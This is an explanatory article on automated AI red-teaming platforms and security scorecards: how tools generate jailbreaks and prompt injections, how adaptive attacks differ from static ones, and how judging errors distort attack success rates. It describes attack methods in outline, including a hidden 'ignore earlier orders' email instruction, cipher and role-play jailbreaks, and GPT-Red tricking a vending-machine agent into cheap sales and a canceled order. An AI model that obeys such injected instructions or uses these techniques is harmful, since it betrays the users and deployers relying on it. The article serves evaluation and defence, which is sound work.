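# Automated red-teaming platforms and the reliability of AI security scorecards

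## What are automated red-teaming platforms and AI security scorecards?

An automated red-teaming platform is software that generates hostile inputs, sends them to an AI model or application, and scores the responses. A scorecard is a published grade, score or ranking of models by how well they resist attack. Many scorecards are made with these platforms. A company sends the same kinds of attack to many models, uses a program to judge the answers, and publishes the totals.

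Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build them, called developers, train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with weapons or fraud. That training is imperfect, so a business that wants to connect a model to its customers or data has good reason to ask how easily an attacker could get around it. A scorecard is a quick way to find out. In late November 2026, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, which the application-security company F5 updates every month, ranked Claude Sonnet 5 first with 98.00 points and GPT-6 Luna tenth with 89.15. Several names on the list include a setting ("Grok 4.7 High", "Claude Fable 5.1 Max Effort") because a model can behave differently at different settings. Testers call the model or application they are testing the target, and a proper description of a target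 includes its exact version and settings.

### Jailbreaks, system prompts and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts handmade jailbreaks into two families. Some create a conflict between two parts of a model's training. For instance, asking the model to play a character without scruples makes its training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Others put the request into a form, such as a cipher or a rare language, that the model can understand but that its safety training did not cover.

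Most applications also have a system prompt: standing instructions that a deployer gives the model before any user writes to it. A bank might tell the model that it is a financial assistant and should keep its answers short. The model receives these instructions as text, in the same stream as everything else it reads. NIST traces many weaknesses of AI applications to this design. Data and instructions have no separate channels, so a passage that should be mere data can work as a command. (Databases have suffered from a similar flaw for decades, under the name of SQL injection.)

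Prompt injection exploits that flaw by placing hostile instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or a document. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection and keeps "direct" for users who type such instructions themselves. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, gives the example of an assistant that summarizes a user's email. A scammer sends a message with a hidden instruction to ignore earlier orders and show a malicious link. The assistant follows the instruction, the user clicks, and the link installs malware or sends data out. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker. In August, prompt injection came first for the third time running in a new edition of the security nonprofit OWASP's (2026) list of the top risks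 in applications of this kind. Recorded incidents are still fairly few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

### The bare model and the deployed application

A bare model takes in text and returns text. An application adds a system prompt, filters and document stores, and often tools for sending email or running code. Testing one is therefore a poor substitute for testing the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attack that works on a model may fail against a finished product, and that testers who look only at the model will miss faults elsewhere. In one of their operations, on an AI application for processing video, the weak point was an outdated video component. An attacker could have used a specially made file to reach the company's internal systems without involving the language model.

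F5's *LLM evaluation* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 did well on the company's test of bare models but failed to withstand the more persistent attacks in its agentic tests, which examine how a model holds up when it works through many steps on its own. A public ranking cannot include the system prompt, filters and permissions of each reader's own product, so at best it describes one component of what the reader will deploy. Red-teaming tools can usually test either a model or an application. Promptfoo's *Getting started*, the introduction to a widely used open-source tool, explains how to attack a live application and, for readers who don't have one yet, how to test a prompt together with a model.

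### One test from start to finish

A test begins with a seed prompt, a plain harmful request that the platform turns into attack variants. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, quote one from an earlier study that asks for guidance on creating a phishing website. Most models would refuse this request as written, so the platform might add a fictional frame, encode the words, or spread the request over several innocent-looking messages. An attack is adaptive if it changes in response to the target's answers and static if it doesn't. The collection of attacks is the test set, which vendors (companies that sell AI security testing or protection) also call an attack pack.

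The platform sends the variant to the target and records the response. Then a judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether the attack succeeded. In Chouldechova and colleagues' notation, a transformation τ turns the seed prompt P into τ(P); the target L, with settings φ, returns the response R = L(τ(P); φ); and the judge J(R; P) gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The judge assesses the response against the original request P rather than the transformed version τ(P), so a fluent answer to the cover story that contains nothing about phishing should get a 0.

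A platform calculates an attack success rate, or ASR, by adding up the verdicts and dividing by the number of seed prompts. Despite its name, an ASR normally gives the share of attack *goals* achieved, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, and a platform may make many attempts at each goal. Suppose it makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, scattered over 30 goals. For the same model, a one-shot rate, which counts a single attempt per goal, would be about 5 percent, while a best-of-ten rate, which counts a goal as achieved if any of its ten attempts succeeds, would be 30 percent. Vendors also differ over which attacks they leave out. The rate in Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Agent Report* covers only attacks that drew a valid response and omits those that ended in an error. No version of the ASR measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless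 requests, so a model that refused everything would have a perfect score.

Real platforms follow this sequence but use their own terms for the steps. In Promptfoo's *Architecture*, "plugins" generate hostile inputs for a given type of weakness, such as leaking personal data, and "strategies" are the methods of delivering them. The tool sends the combined "probes" to the target, has a model grade the answers, and produces a report listing each weakness's type and severity, the attack that exposed it and steps to mitigate it. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* bundles attack strategies, datasets and scoring into a "scenario", which the user runs against a target with one command.

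### From finding faults to measuring rates

Red teaming began as manual work. In cybersecurity, a red team plays the attacker against its own side to find what the defenders have overlooked. The official US definition for AI is similar: NIST's glossary describes *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort "to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system." Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first mainly to look for conventional security holes and for ways to fool older machine-learning models. After ChatGPT's release, products built on language models multiplied, and by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that this volume made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built PyRIT, which brought a major shift toward red teaming supported by automation. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic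 Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) gives similar reasons for the wider move to software: skilled testers are expensive and slow, and they can be inconsistent in what they cover.

Some researchers think red teaming lost some of its original value when it was applied to AI. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed cases and literature and found it unclear what AI red teaming meant. They wrote that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater." *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) contrasts the original exercise in critical thinking with a narrow search for flaws in individual models, which overlooks how models, users and their surroundings interact.

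The most important change for scorecards is the shift from examples to numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teaming used to yield qualitative information, such as that an attack works or a safeguard has a hole. People now increasingly use it to produce attack success rates (ASRs), which they cite as evidence that one system is safer than another. But finding a fault is a different task from measuring a rate, even when the same software does both.

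One example is enough to show that a fault exists. If a tester gets a bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance, the bank has something to fix, however many attempts it took, and it hardly matters whether those attempts were typical. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism. A good searcher also drops unproductive approaches and concentrates on promising ones. Promptfoo has a procedure that works this way. It writes follow-up attacks that take failed attempts into account, and stops when it detects a vulnerability or reaches a limit.

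To measure a success rate, the tester has to decide in advance which goals to include, what counts as success and how many attempts each goal gets, and then stick to that plan, because shifting the sample toward attacks that work inflates the rate. Even a rate measured this way applies only to the attackers and attacks tested. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that in a public red-teaming contest the security company held in November 2026, some 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts against about two dozen models, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, roughly one in four, succeeded even once, so the average doesn't describe the typical participant, who had no successes, or the best ones.

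People and software can both do either task. That contest's rate came from human attackers, and Microsoft's team once measured gender bias in an image generator by sending each prompt 50 times and labeling the pictures by hand. The tasks differ in purpose. One of Bullwinkel and colleagues' eight lessons is that AI red teaming "is not safety benchmarking". They say that a benchmark makes it easy to compare models on a common dataset but covers only harms that somebody has already defined. Red teaming takes far more human effort and can find new ones. By that distinction, most scorecards are benchmarks, even though red-teaming software produces them.

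A low rate is therefore weak evidence that no serious fault exists. NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate the vulnerabilities that attackers with more time, resources or luck could exploit. Some toolmakers give their users a similar warning. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, part of the documentation for an AI agent toolkit, warns that a clean run does not prove safety, because a model judged the results and the list of cases was finite.

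### Who makes the tools and who publishes the scores

*The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026) compares sixteen tools, ten of them open source. Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI, is the most popular of these by GitHub stars, with about 27,000 in November 2026. It suits teams that want to test their own application at every release. NVIDIA's garak probes a model for jailbreaks, injection and leaks. Security teams can use the PyRIT framework to script longer attacks. Anyone can run these tools, and the results usually stay with whoever ran them.

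Commercial platforms offer red-teaming as a managed service, often together with products that block attacks. SPLX, which the security company Zscaler agreed to buy in 2025, tests AI assistants and agents. Enkrypt AI is the only one of the six commercial platforms in the comparison that publishes its prices, with paid plans from $149 a month. F5 entered the field by buying the startup CalypsoAI, whose library of attacks grows by more than 10,000 prompts a month, according to F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards*. F5 also publishes two scores. CASI measures a model's resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections, and ARS measures how well it holds up in agentic use. Gray Swan, another commercial publisher, has a tracker with reports on 78 models.

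Nonprofit groups also publish rankings. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and ranked them by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) describes a scheme, promoted by the Cloud Security Alliance, that gave more than 40 models letter grades from A to F. Security was one of six components, along with others such as transparency and reputation.

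Benchmarking organizations compare AI models as their business or mission. One is Artificial Analysis, a firm best known for ranking models by ability, speed and price. Another is the industry consortium MLCommons, which runs AILuminate, a family of safety and security tests with about 59,600 prompts, and has used it to test 109 models, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

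Finally, developers test their own models, as Microsoft did with its Phi series before release. They also supply testing tools and services. Microsoft distributes PyRIT for free, and OpenAI's *Red teaming* directs programmers to Promptfoo and offers large customers a managed service. A single company may therefore build a model, own a tool for attacking it and sell the testing.

### Who uses scorecards, and for what

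Publishers aim their scores mainly at chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's security. F5's *How CISOs can measure AI security risk* (2026) lists decisions in which they might use a score: which model to approve for a given purpose, what to ask a supplier whose product contains a model, and whether a team may swap its model for a cheaper one. F5 reports a 78-point difference between two small models in the Qwen family, so a swap that makes little difference to the bill may matter a good deal for security. F5 sells in this market and is recommending its own index, but companies do face these decisions. Sima adds that scores can serve as evidence for auditors. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) suggests holding back a deployment when a new version of a model does worse against certain leading attacks.

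Governments also buy models. Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools* (2026) reported in March that GSA, the US government's central purchasing agency, has joined with NIST to develop consistent ways of testing AI systems before federal agencies rely on them. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* links this work to USAi, a platform agencies use to try out and buy models.

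Scores are also easy to report. Trade outlets cover new rankings much as they would any product launch, as Milburn (2026) did in *F5 launches AI security leaderboards for model risk assessment*, and Gray Swan gives journalists charts, data and a ready-made citation. Some results reach a much wider public. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), used AILuminate to report that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings in ordinary use, and that every model tested did worse under attempted jailbreaks.

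## How do platforms generate their attacks?

An automated testing platform usually builds an attack in several steps. It starts from a list of harms, obtains a seed prompt for each, and disguises the prompt. It may then continue the attack through a whole conversation, and it keeps or repeats what works. Promptfoo, garak and PyRIT all automate these steps but divide the work differently. Promptfoo writes many of its prompts specifically for the application under test, garak relies more on a large library of attacks, and PyRIT provides components that a security team assembles itself.

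### From a list of harms to a seed prompt

The list of harms limits what a test can find. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists weapons, drugs and hate speech, but also concerns specific to businesses, such as a chatbot that recommends a competitor or agrees to a contract. Users can choose categories one by one or load a selection based on a framework such as OWASP's top ten. They can also write their own rules, for instance that the bot must never issue a refund after the return window has closed. In garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)*, the list is a tree with four main branches: chat, tasks, meta and safety. One of the five entries in the safety branch's "Illegal" category is giving out product keys for software.

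Promptfoo then has a model write seed prompts for each harm, five per category by default, from a description of what the application does, who uses it and which data it may access. For example, a hospital's assistant might receive requests for other patients' records, phrased as a patient or doctor would phrase them. Promptfoo warns that the choice of attacking model is "extremely important" and that most models produce poor attacks when users generate them locally. Two teams that run the same version of Promptfoo on the same target can therefore send quite different prompts. Promptfoo also warns that some developers, including Anthropic, may close the account of anyone who uses their models to generate attacks. The prompts are in English by default, but Promptfoo suggests adding languages with little training data, such as Bengali or Swahili, because they often expose weaknesses that developers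 have fixed in English.

garak calls its attacks probes and has more than 190 of them, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. The maintainers are choosy about new ones. Under the rules in garak's *Writing a Probe*, a probe has to differ from the existing ones, and a paper or an experiment has to show that it unlocks something somewhere. It should also have at least about 30 prompts, because garak reports a percentage for each probe and a percentage based on one prompt means little. By default the tool collects five responses to every prompt. PyRIT loads its seed prompts from datasets, and its standard scenarios cover hundreds of objectives, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT*.

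A tester should know how the target responds to a direct request before crediting an attack with a success. If a model already gives out product keys when asked, disguising the request adds nothing. In July 2026, garak's feature for checking this was still experimental and incomplete.

### Disguises, conversations and selection

The simplest disguises are mechanical changes that a program can make without another model, such as encoding the request, swapping letters for look-alikes, converting the text to speech or an image, or inserting it into a well-known jailbreak template. Other disguises reframe the request, for instance as academic research or a math problem. PyRIT's users can stack these components, called converters, so that one rephrases a prompt and the next translates it. Promptfoo can also chain its methods, and FAR.AI has a toolkit for recombining attack techniques. Because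 garak separates an attack's technique from its goal, users can apply one role-play to many harms, or many techniques to one harm. Combining 20 techniques with 50 goals makes 1,000 attacks.

In a multi-turn attack, a model plays the attacker in a conversation with the target. One common method starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually, going back a step when the target refuses. This requires a judge during the attack as well as at the end. In Microsoft's description of PyRIT, a scoring component checks whether the target blocked the last message or the attack achieved its objective, and the attack can use the result to choose its next move. One of Promptfoo's attacking agents also keeps track of which approaches have worked on the target across the whole scan.

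Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* lists a cost and an expected increase in attack success rate (ASR) for each method. Most encodings have a low cost and raise the ASR by 20 to 30 percent. Methods in which a model keeps refining a prompt raise it by 60 to 80 percent, and escalating conversations raise it by 70 to 90 percent, both at high cost. These figures are rough guides at best. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), static disguises succeeded in 0.17 percent of about 50,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent of about 50,000 against Claude Fable 5. The best adaptive method, which explores several lines of attack as branches of a tree, succeeded in 5 to 9 percent of attempts, depending on the target. The methods rank in the same order as in Promptfoo's list, but the numbers are far lower. This may be partly because four of five judges had to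 call a response harmful for an attempt to count as a success.

Platforms can select attacks both during a run and between runs. Promptfoo selects during a run through follow-up attacks, which are limited to a set number of tokens, the small units of text that models process. Its separate "retry" option selects between runs by adding test cases that the target failed in the past. This is sensible for a team repairing its own product, since old faults come back, but it would be an unfair way to compare models, because the extra cases are attacks already known to work on one of them.

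### A test set written by AI agents

Platforms can automate most of the work of devising new attacks. In August 2025, CalypsoAI (2025), the startup that F5 later bought, announced that AI agents had written its entire monthly test set for the first time. The agents reviewed more than 3,000 online publications about the weaknesses of language models and identified 300 candidate attacks that were new to the company. They submitted 20 of these to CalypsoAI's researchers for approval. The agents then wrote 10,000 prompts, testing variations to find the best form of each attack "for various models". Average scores fell by 12.5 percent that month. CalypsoAI used the process again in September and said it was dramatically faster than red teaming led by people.

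Attacks that were new to CalypsoAI may already have been public. MathPrompt, the attack the company highlighted in August, hides a harmful request in mathematical notation, and Promptfoo offers an attack of the same name and kind. Such overlap is to be expected, since the process starts with reading publications. The agents turned public research into a large test set within a month, with people checking a list of 20 ideas. CalypsoAI did not name the models on which the agents tried out their prompts. This matters for a ranking because attacks refined on some of the ranked models may be more effective against those models than against the rest.

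### GPT-Red, a model trained to attack

CalypsoAI's agents worked from attacks that people had already described. OpenAI has gone further and trained a model to find attacks by practice. In earlier work, it had one model brainstorm harmful goals and trained another to achieve them. By December 2025, it was using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, to look for attacks on its browser agent (OpenAI, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). In July 2026, it presented GPT-Red, a version of GPT-5.5 trained further with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

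GPT-Red learned by attacking other models, the defenders, which were learning at the same time. In each round, a defender had an ordinary job to do, such as searching the web or handling email. GPT-Red received a hostile goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data, and control over one thing the defender would read, such as a single search result or email. It could test drafts on the defender and revise them based on the responses before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks rejected submissions that broke the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker couldn't reach. GPT-Red earned a reward if a valid attack achieved its goal, and the defender earned one if it resisted the attack and still finished its job. Once the defenders had learned to resist one trick, GPT-Red had to find another. In early trials with a single defender, GPT-Red tended to settle on a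 narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used a varied group of defenders.

In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues tested whether an attacker does better when it can learn from its failures. They had an untrained attacking model query a defender, either making independent attempts or seeing the results of its earlier ones, with the same number of queries in both conditions. The model broke more of the test cases when it could see its earlier results, and this advantage grew as the number of queries rose.

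The main comparison used scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios and the human contestants in 13 percent. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the contestants when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better once it could query the target. Some of GPT-Red's lead therefore comes from practice on the target and some from its training. On ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easy ones but then stopped making progress. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth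 over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and canceled another customer's order.

OpenAI said it made this effort because its latest models had already "saturated" the commonly used tests of robustness. This matters for scorecards because models score so close to the maximum on a saturated test that it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model at the time, scored above 97 percent on several of the company's own prompt-injection benchmarks for browsing and developer tools.

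GPT-5.6 also shows how much a score depends on the source of the attacks. OpenAI trained the model using GPT-Red's attacks, after which it failed on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, those that come in the chat itself. Wallace and colleagues also tested it on strong attacks and whole types of task that they had kept out of the training, and it resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of the attacks, depending on the test. The two results are for different kinds of injection, and scoring errors made a perfect result impossible on some of the tests. Even so, the 0.05 percent figure alone would make the model look much more secure than the two results do together.

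### The same targets under static and adaptive attack

GPT-Red's attacks are adaptive while it revises them in response to the target, but sending the finished prompts unchanged to another model is a static test. Static tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and they use the same prompts for every model. Their weakness is that they don't reproduce how real attackers keep trying after a refusal.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared original and rewritten prompt injections on seven models. It tested browser agents, which read web pages and act on them for a user. Most of the injections in its collection came from real websites. For each of 1,024 tasks, the team first tried the injection unchanged. If it failed, one model reviewed what had gone wrong and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all. The user's task, the rest of the page and the predefined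 criterion for success stayed the same.

| Target | Original injection | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

All seven models look safe on the static test, and Kimi K2 looks safer than Sonnet 5. Under adaptive attack, Sonnet 5 ranks first by a wide margin and Kimi K2 ranks last. The static ranking rested on very few successful attacks, about 6 against Kimi K2 and 21 against Sonnet 5, out of 1,024 tasks each.

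The columns also differ in the number of attempts, because the first gives the success rate for a single attempt and the second gives the rate of at least one success in 64. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For Sonnet 5, with *p* at 2.05 percent and *K* at 64, this gives 73 percent. That is an upper limit, since repetition helps less when some tasks are much harder than others. But it is far above the adaptive attack's 31 percent, so the Sonnet 5 result alone can't show that rewriting helped. For Kimi K2, the limit is about 32 percent and the adaptive attack reached 95 percent, which repetition can't plausibly explain. OpenAI's experiment with equal numbers of queries also suggests that rewriting helps.

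The choice of goals also changed the gaps between models. When the goal was only to alter the agent's answer, the adaptive attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 41 percent of cases and against Kimi K2 in 97 percent. When the goal was to make the agent change something in an application, the rates were 8 and 91 percent. A test set with mostly the second kind of goal would make Sonnet 5's lead look much larger.

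Static tests can mislead buyers of defenses in the same way. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested two ways of protecting a small Llama model. One reminds the model of its safety obligations, and the other, called spotlighting, marks part of the prompt as mere data. The two were indistinguishable on 300 fixed prompts, where the reminder let through 8.0 percent of attacks and spotlighting 7.0 percent. Against an adaptive attacker, the reminder let through 16.3 percent and spotlighting 31.3 percent. Spotlighting probably did worse because an attacker with several attempts can argue the model out of treating text as data.

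Static tests persist partly because adaptive attacks are expensive to run. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that several defenses with low attack success rates on static tests had rates of up to 50 percent under adaptive attack. Its adaptive attacks covered only 40 cases because running them on every case would have cost too much. Those cases came from a subset already known to be vulnerable, so 50 percent is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

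### How the attacks can favor some targets

The same prompts can be a harder test for some models on a scorecard than for others, depending largely on which models were used to develop the attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defender models, then tried the attacks that had beaten each one on the other eight. Many did not transfer well because GPT-Red had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. A test set refined on two models and then run on ten will therefore tend to make the eight new models look more robust than they are. Models released after the test set may have the same advantage, since the attacks can't have been refined on them.

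*RATION* (2026), a paper on an access-control system for AI agents, acknowledges this problem in its own results. Its adaptive attacks had up to 200 runs per task to get past RATION. The comparison with rival defenses did not include attacks optimized against each of them, so it may understate how vulnerable the rivals are. This bias worked against RATION, but a company that refined its attacks on competitors' products would bias the comparison in its own favor.

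Transfer is uneven, though, and some attacks carry over very well. Saved attacks from GPT-Red's training worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. In Chen and colleagues' study, adaptive attacks succeeded on all seven targets for 284 of the 1,024 tasks, although the attacker had worked on each target separately. Adaptive testing avoids the transfer problem by tailoring attacks to each target, but its results also depend on the attacking model. Two of the three models that wrote Chen and colleagues' attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1, were also targets. An attacker might do unusually well against a copy of itself, but these two did not stand out in the results, since Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Kimi K2 did about as badly.

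The kind of attack also affects how models compare. In the red-team study of Anthropic's models, a single persuasive message succeeded in 7.63 percent of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1, 3.00 percent against Opus 4.8 and 0.42 percent against Fable 5. A scorecard based on that method alone would make Fable 5.1 look about 18 times as vulnerable as Fable 5. With the tree-shaped search, the highest rate among the three models was less than twice the lowest.

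A tester can also give some models a larger attack budget than others, sometimes by accident. Chen and colleagues set the same limit of 64 attempts for every target. A token limit, like Promptfoo's, is less equal if it counts the target's replies, because models that write longer replies get fewer attempts. Developers' rate limits can also restrict testing. In spring 2025, Google allowed CalypsoAI only two requests a minute to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a set of 10,000 prompts would have taken about three and a half days to run once. CalypsoAI left the model out of that edition, which was fairer than ranking it on a reduced test.

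Finally, developers can also read about published attacks and patch their models against them. Promptfoo says that static methods are "often patched in the foundation models", so a test made of well-known attacks partly measures how closely a developer follows the literature. In July 2025, CalypsoAI reported that Crescendo, an escalating-conversation attack that Microsoft researchers had published in 2024, was becoming less effective, while two attacks that CalypsoAI had developed itself still worked well. It suggested that developers might be "teaching to the test". CalypsoAI gave no figures and was selling access to its own attacks, but OpenAI's experience supports the general point. An early version of GPT-Red produced an attack that passed off hostile text as the target's own reasoning, which worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1. Other researchers found the same attack independently.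 OpenAI trained its later models to resist it, and the success rate fell below 10 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A test set that relied heavily on this attack would now favor GPT-5.6 over any model whose developer had not yet addressed it, even if the two were equally easy to fool in other ways.

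## How is an attack judged to have succeeded, and what do judging errors do to the score?

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the judge as well as the target. Two judges can give very different rates for the same stored responses. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model than another can rank the two in the wrong order.

### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which might count every response as a success unless it contains a phrase such as "I can't help with that." Rules take little compute and always give the same verdict for the same response, but this one would also count a meaningless reply as a success. A trained classifier learns from labeled examples to sort responses into safe and unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is a common choice, and using it means adopting the view of harm in its training examples.

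A third option is to have a general-purpose language model judge responses using a rubric, a written description of what counts as harmful. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, had three such models rate each response from 1 to 5 and instructed them to ignore any fictional or professional cover story. A rubric is easy to rewrite, but the judge may not follow the new version. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they were unlikely to change their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their own. A company with unusual rules could therefore get scores based on more conventional rules.

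Human judgment is the usual reference standard, though people are slow and disagree with each other. For CAREBench, a second parent relabeled responses to 30 prompts and agreed with the first 78 percent of the time. This is a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Whichever judge is used, someone has to decide whether a vague or wrong answer to a harmful request counts as a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how well judges match human labels, had annotators rate responses on a five-point scale and counted partial compliance or higher as a success. The annotators judged whether the model was willing to help, so malicious code counted even if it wouldn't run. A tester who cares mainly about real-world damage could reasonably exclude the broken code and would then report a lower success rate for the same responses. CAREBench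 is strict in another way, because it fails a model that declines a request and then helps with it anyway.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on guardrails, four automated judges scored the same responses and arrived at different success rates. They disagreed about responses that contained a working program structure without the harmful part, but all four agreed on the direction of the effect the paper was testing. Evaluators also count failed requests differently. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts technical errors as refusals, whereas Palo Alto Networks excludes them from its rate.

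### What errors do to the rate

Testers describe a judge's two kinds of mistake with two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that the judge counts as successes.

Let *a* be the true success rate, with one attempt per goal. Real successes make up a share *a* of the responses, and the judge catches a fraction TPR of them, which adds TPR × *a* to the score. Real failures make up the remaining 1 − *a*, and false alarms among them add FPR × (1 − *a*). On average, then:

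expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable models can get different scores. In their example, attacks succeed half the time against both models, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each. The expected ASRs are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. The following error rates reproduce the example:

| | Model A | Model B |
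|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

The judge misses more successful attacks on model A and raises more false alarms on model B. Its accuracy is the same for both models because accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so a publisher who reported only accuracy would not reveal this difference.

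False alarms matter most when a model is hard to attack. Suppose 1 percent of attacks succeed, and the judge recognizes 90 percent of the successful attacks but also counts 5 percent of the failed ones as successes. The measured attack success rate would average about 5.9 percent, with 0.9 points from real successes and 4.95 from false alarms, so roughly five in six of the counted successes would be false. A model that was twice as vulnerable would score about 6.7 percent, so the scorecard would barely show the difference.

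False positives also accumulate when a single flagged response among many attempts counts as a success. With a false positive rate of only 1 percent and independent errors, a model that resisted all 64 attempts at a goal would have a 47 percent chance of at least one false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem in Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of a prompt. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most effective attack, but it came last once the team multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. The team recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

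### Correcting the rate, and when that fails

Anyone who knows a judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true success rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for model B (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5, so the false difference disappears. The method is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. To use it, a tester needs people to label a sample of responses, because the TPR and FPR are measured against those labels.

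The correction divides by the difference between TPR and FPR, so it becomes unstable when they are close together. If the difference is 0.6, an error of 3 percentage points in the measured ASR becomes an error of 5 points in the corrected rate. If it is 0.1, the same error becomes 30 points. When the two rates are equal, the judge flags harmful and harmless responses equally often, and its verdicts contain no information about *a*. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore requires TPR to be higher than FPR.

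Very low scores also cause problems. If the measured ASR is 3 percent and the FPR is 5 percent, the formula gives a negative success rate, which a tester can only round up to zero. In an extreme case from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the judge caught only about a fifth of the types of fault that people had found, and it flagged nothing in one batch. No adjustment could recover the true rate from that zero. The study concludes that without independent human labels, a reader can't use a judge's rate of 0 percent to put any limit on the true rate.

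A subtler mistake is to save money on human labels by measuring the judge's error rates on one model and applying them to another. Correcting model B's score with model A's error rates gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 0.73, which would widen the apparent gap between two equally vulnerable models from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports a real case from a general-knowledge test. Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions correctly 4.8 points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points. The judge was far better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but its 95 percent interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to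 53 points ahead.

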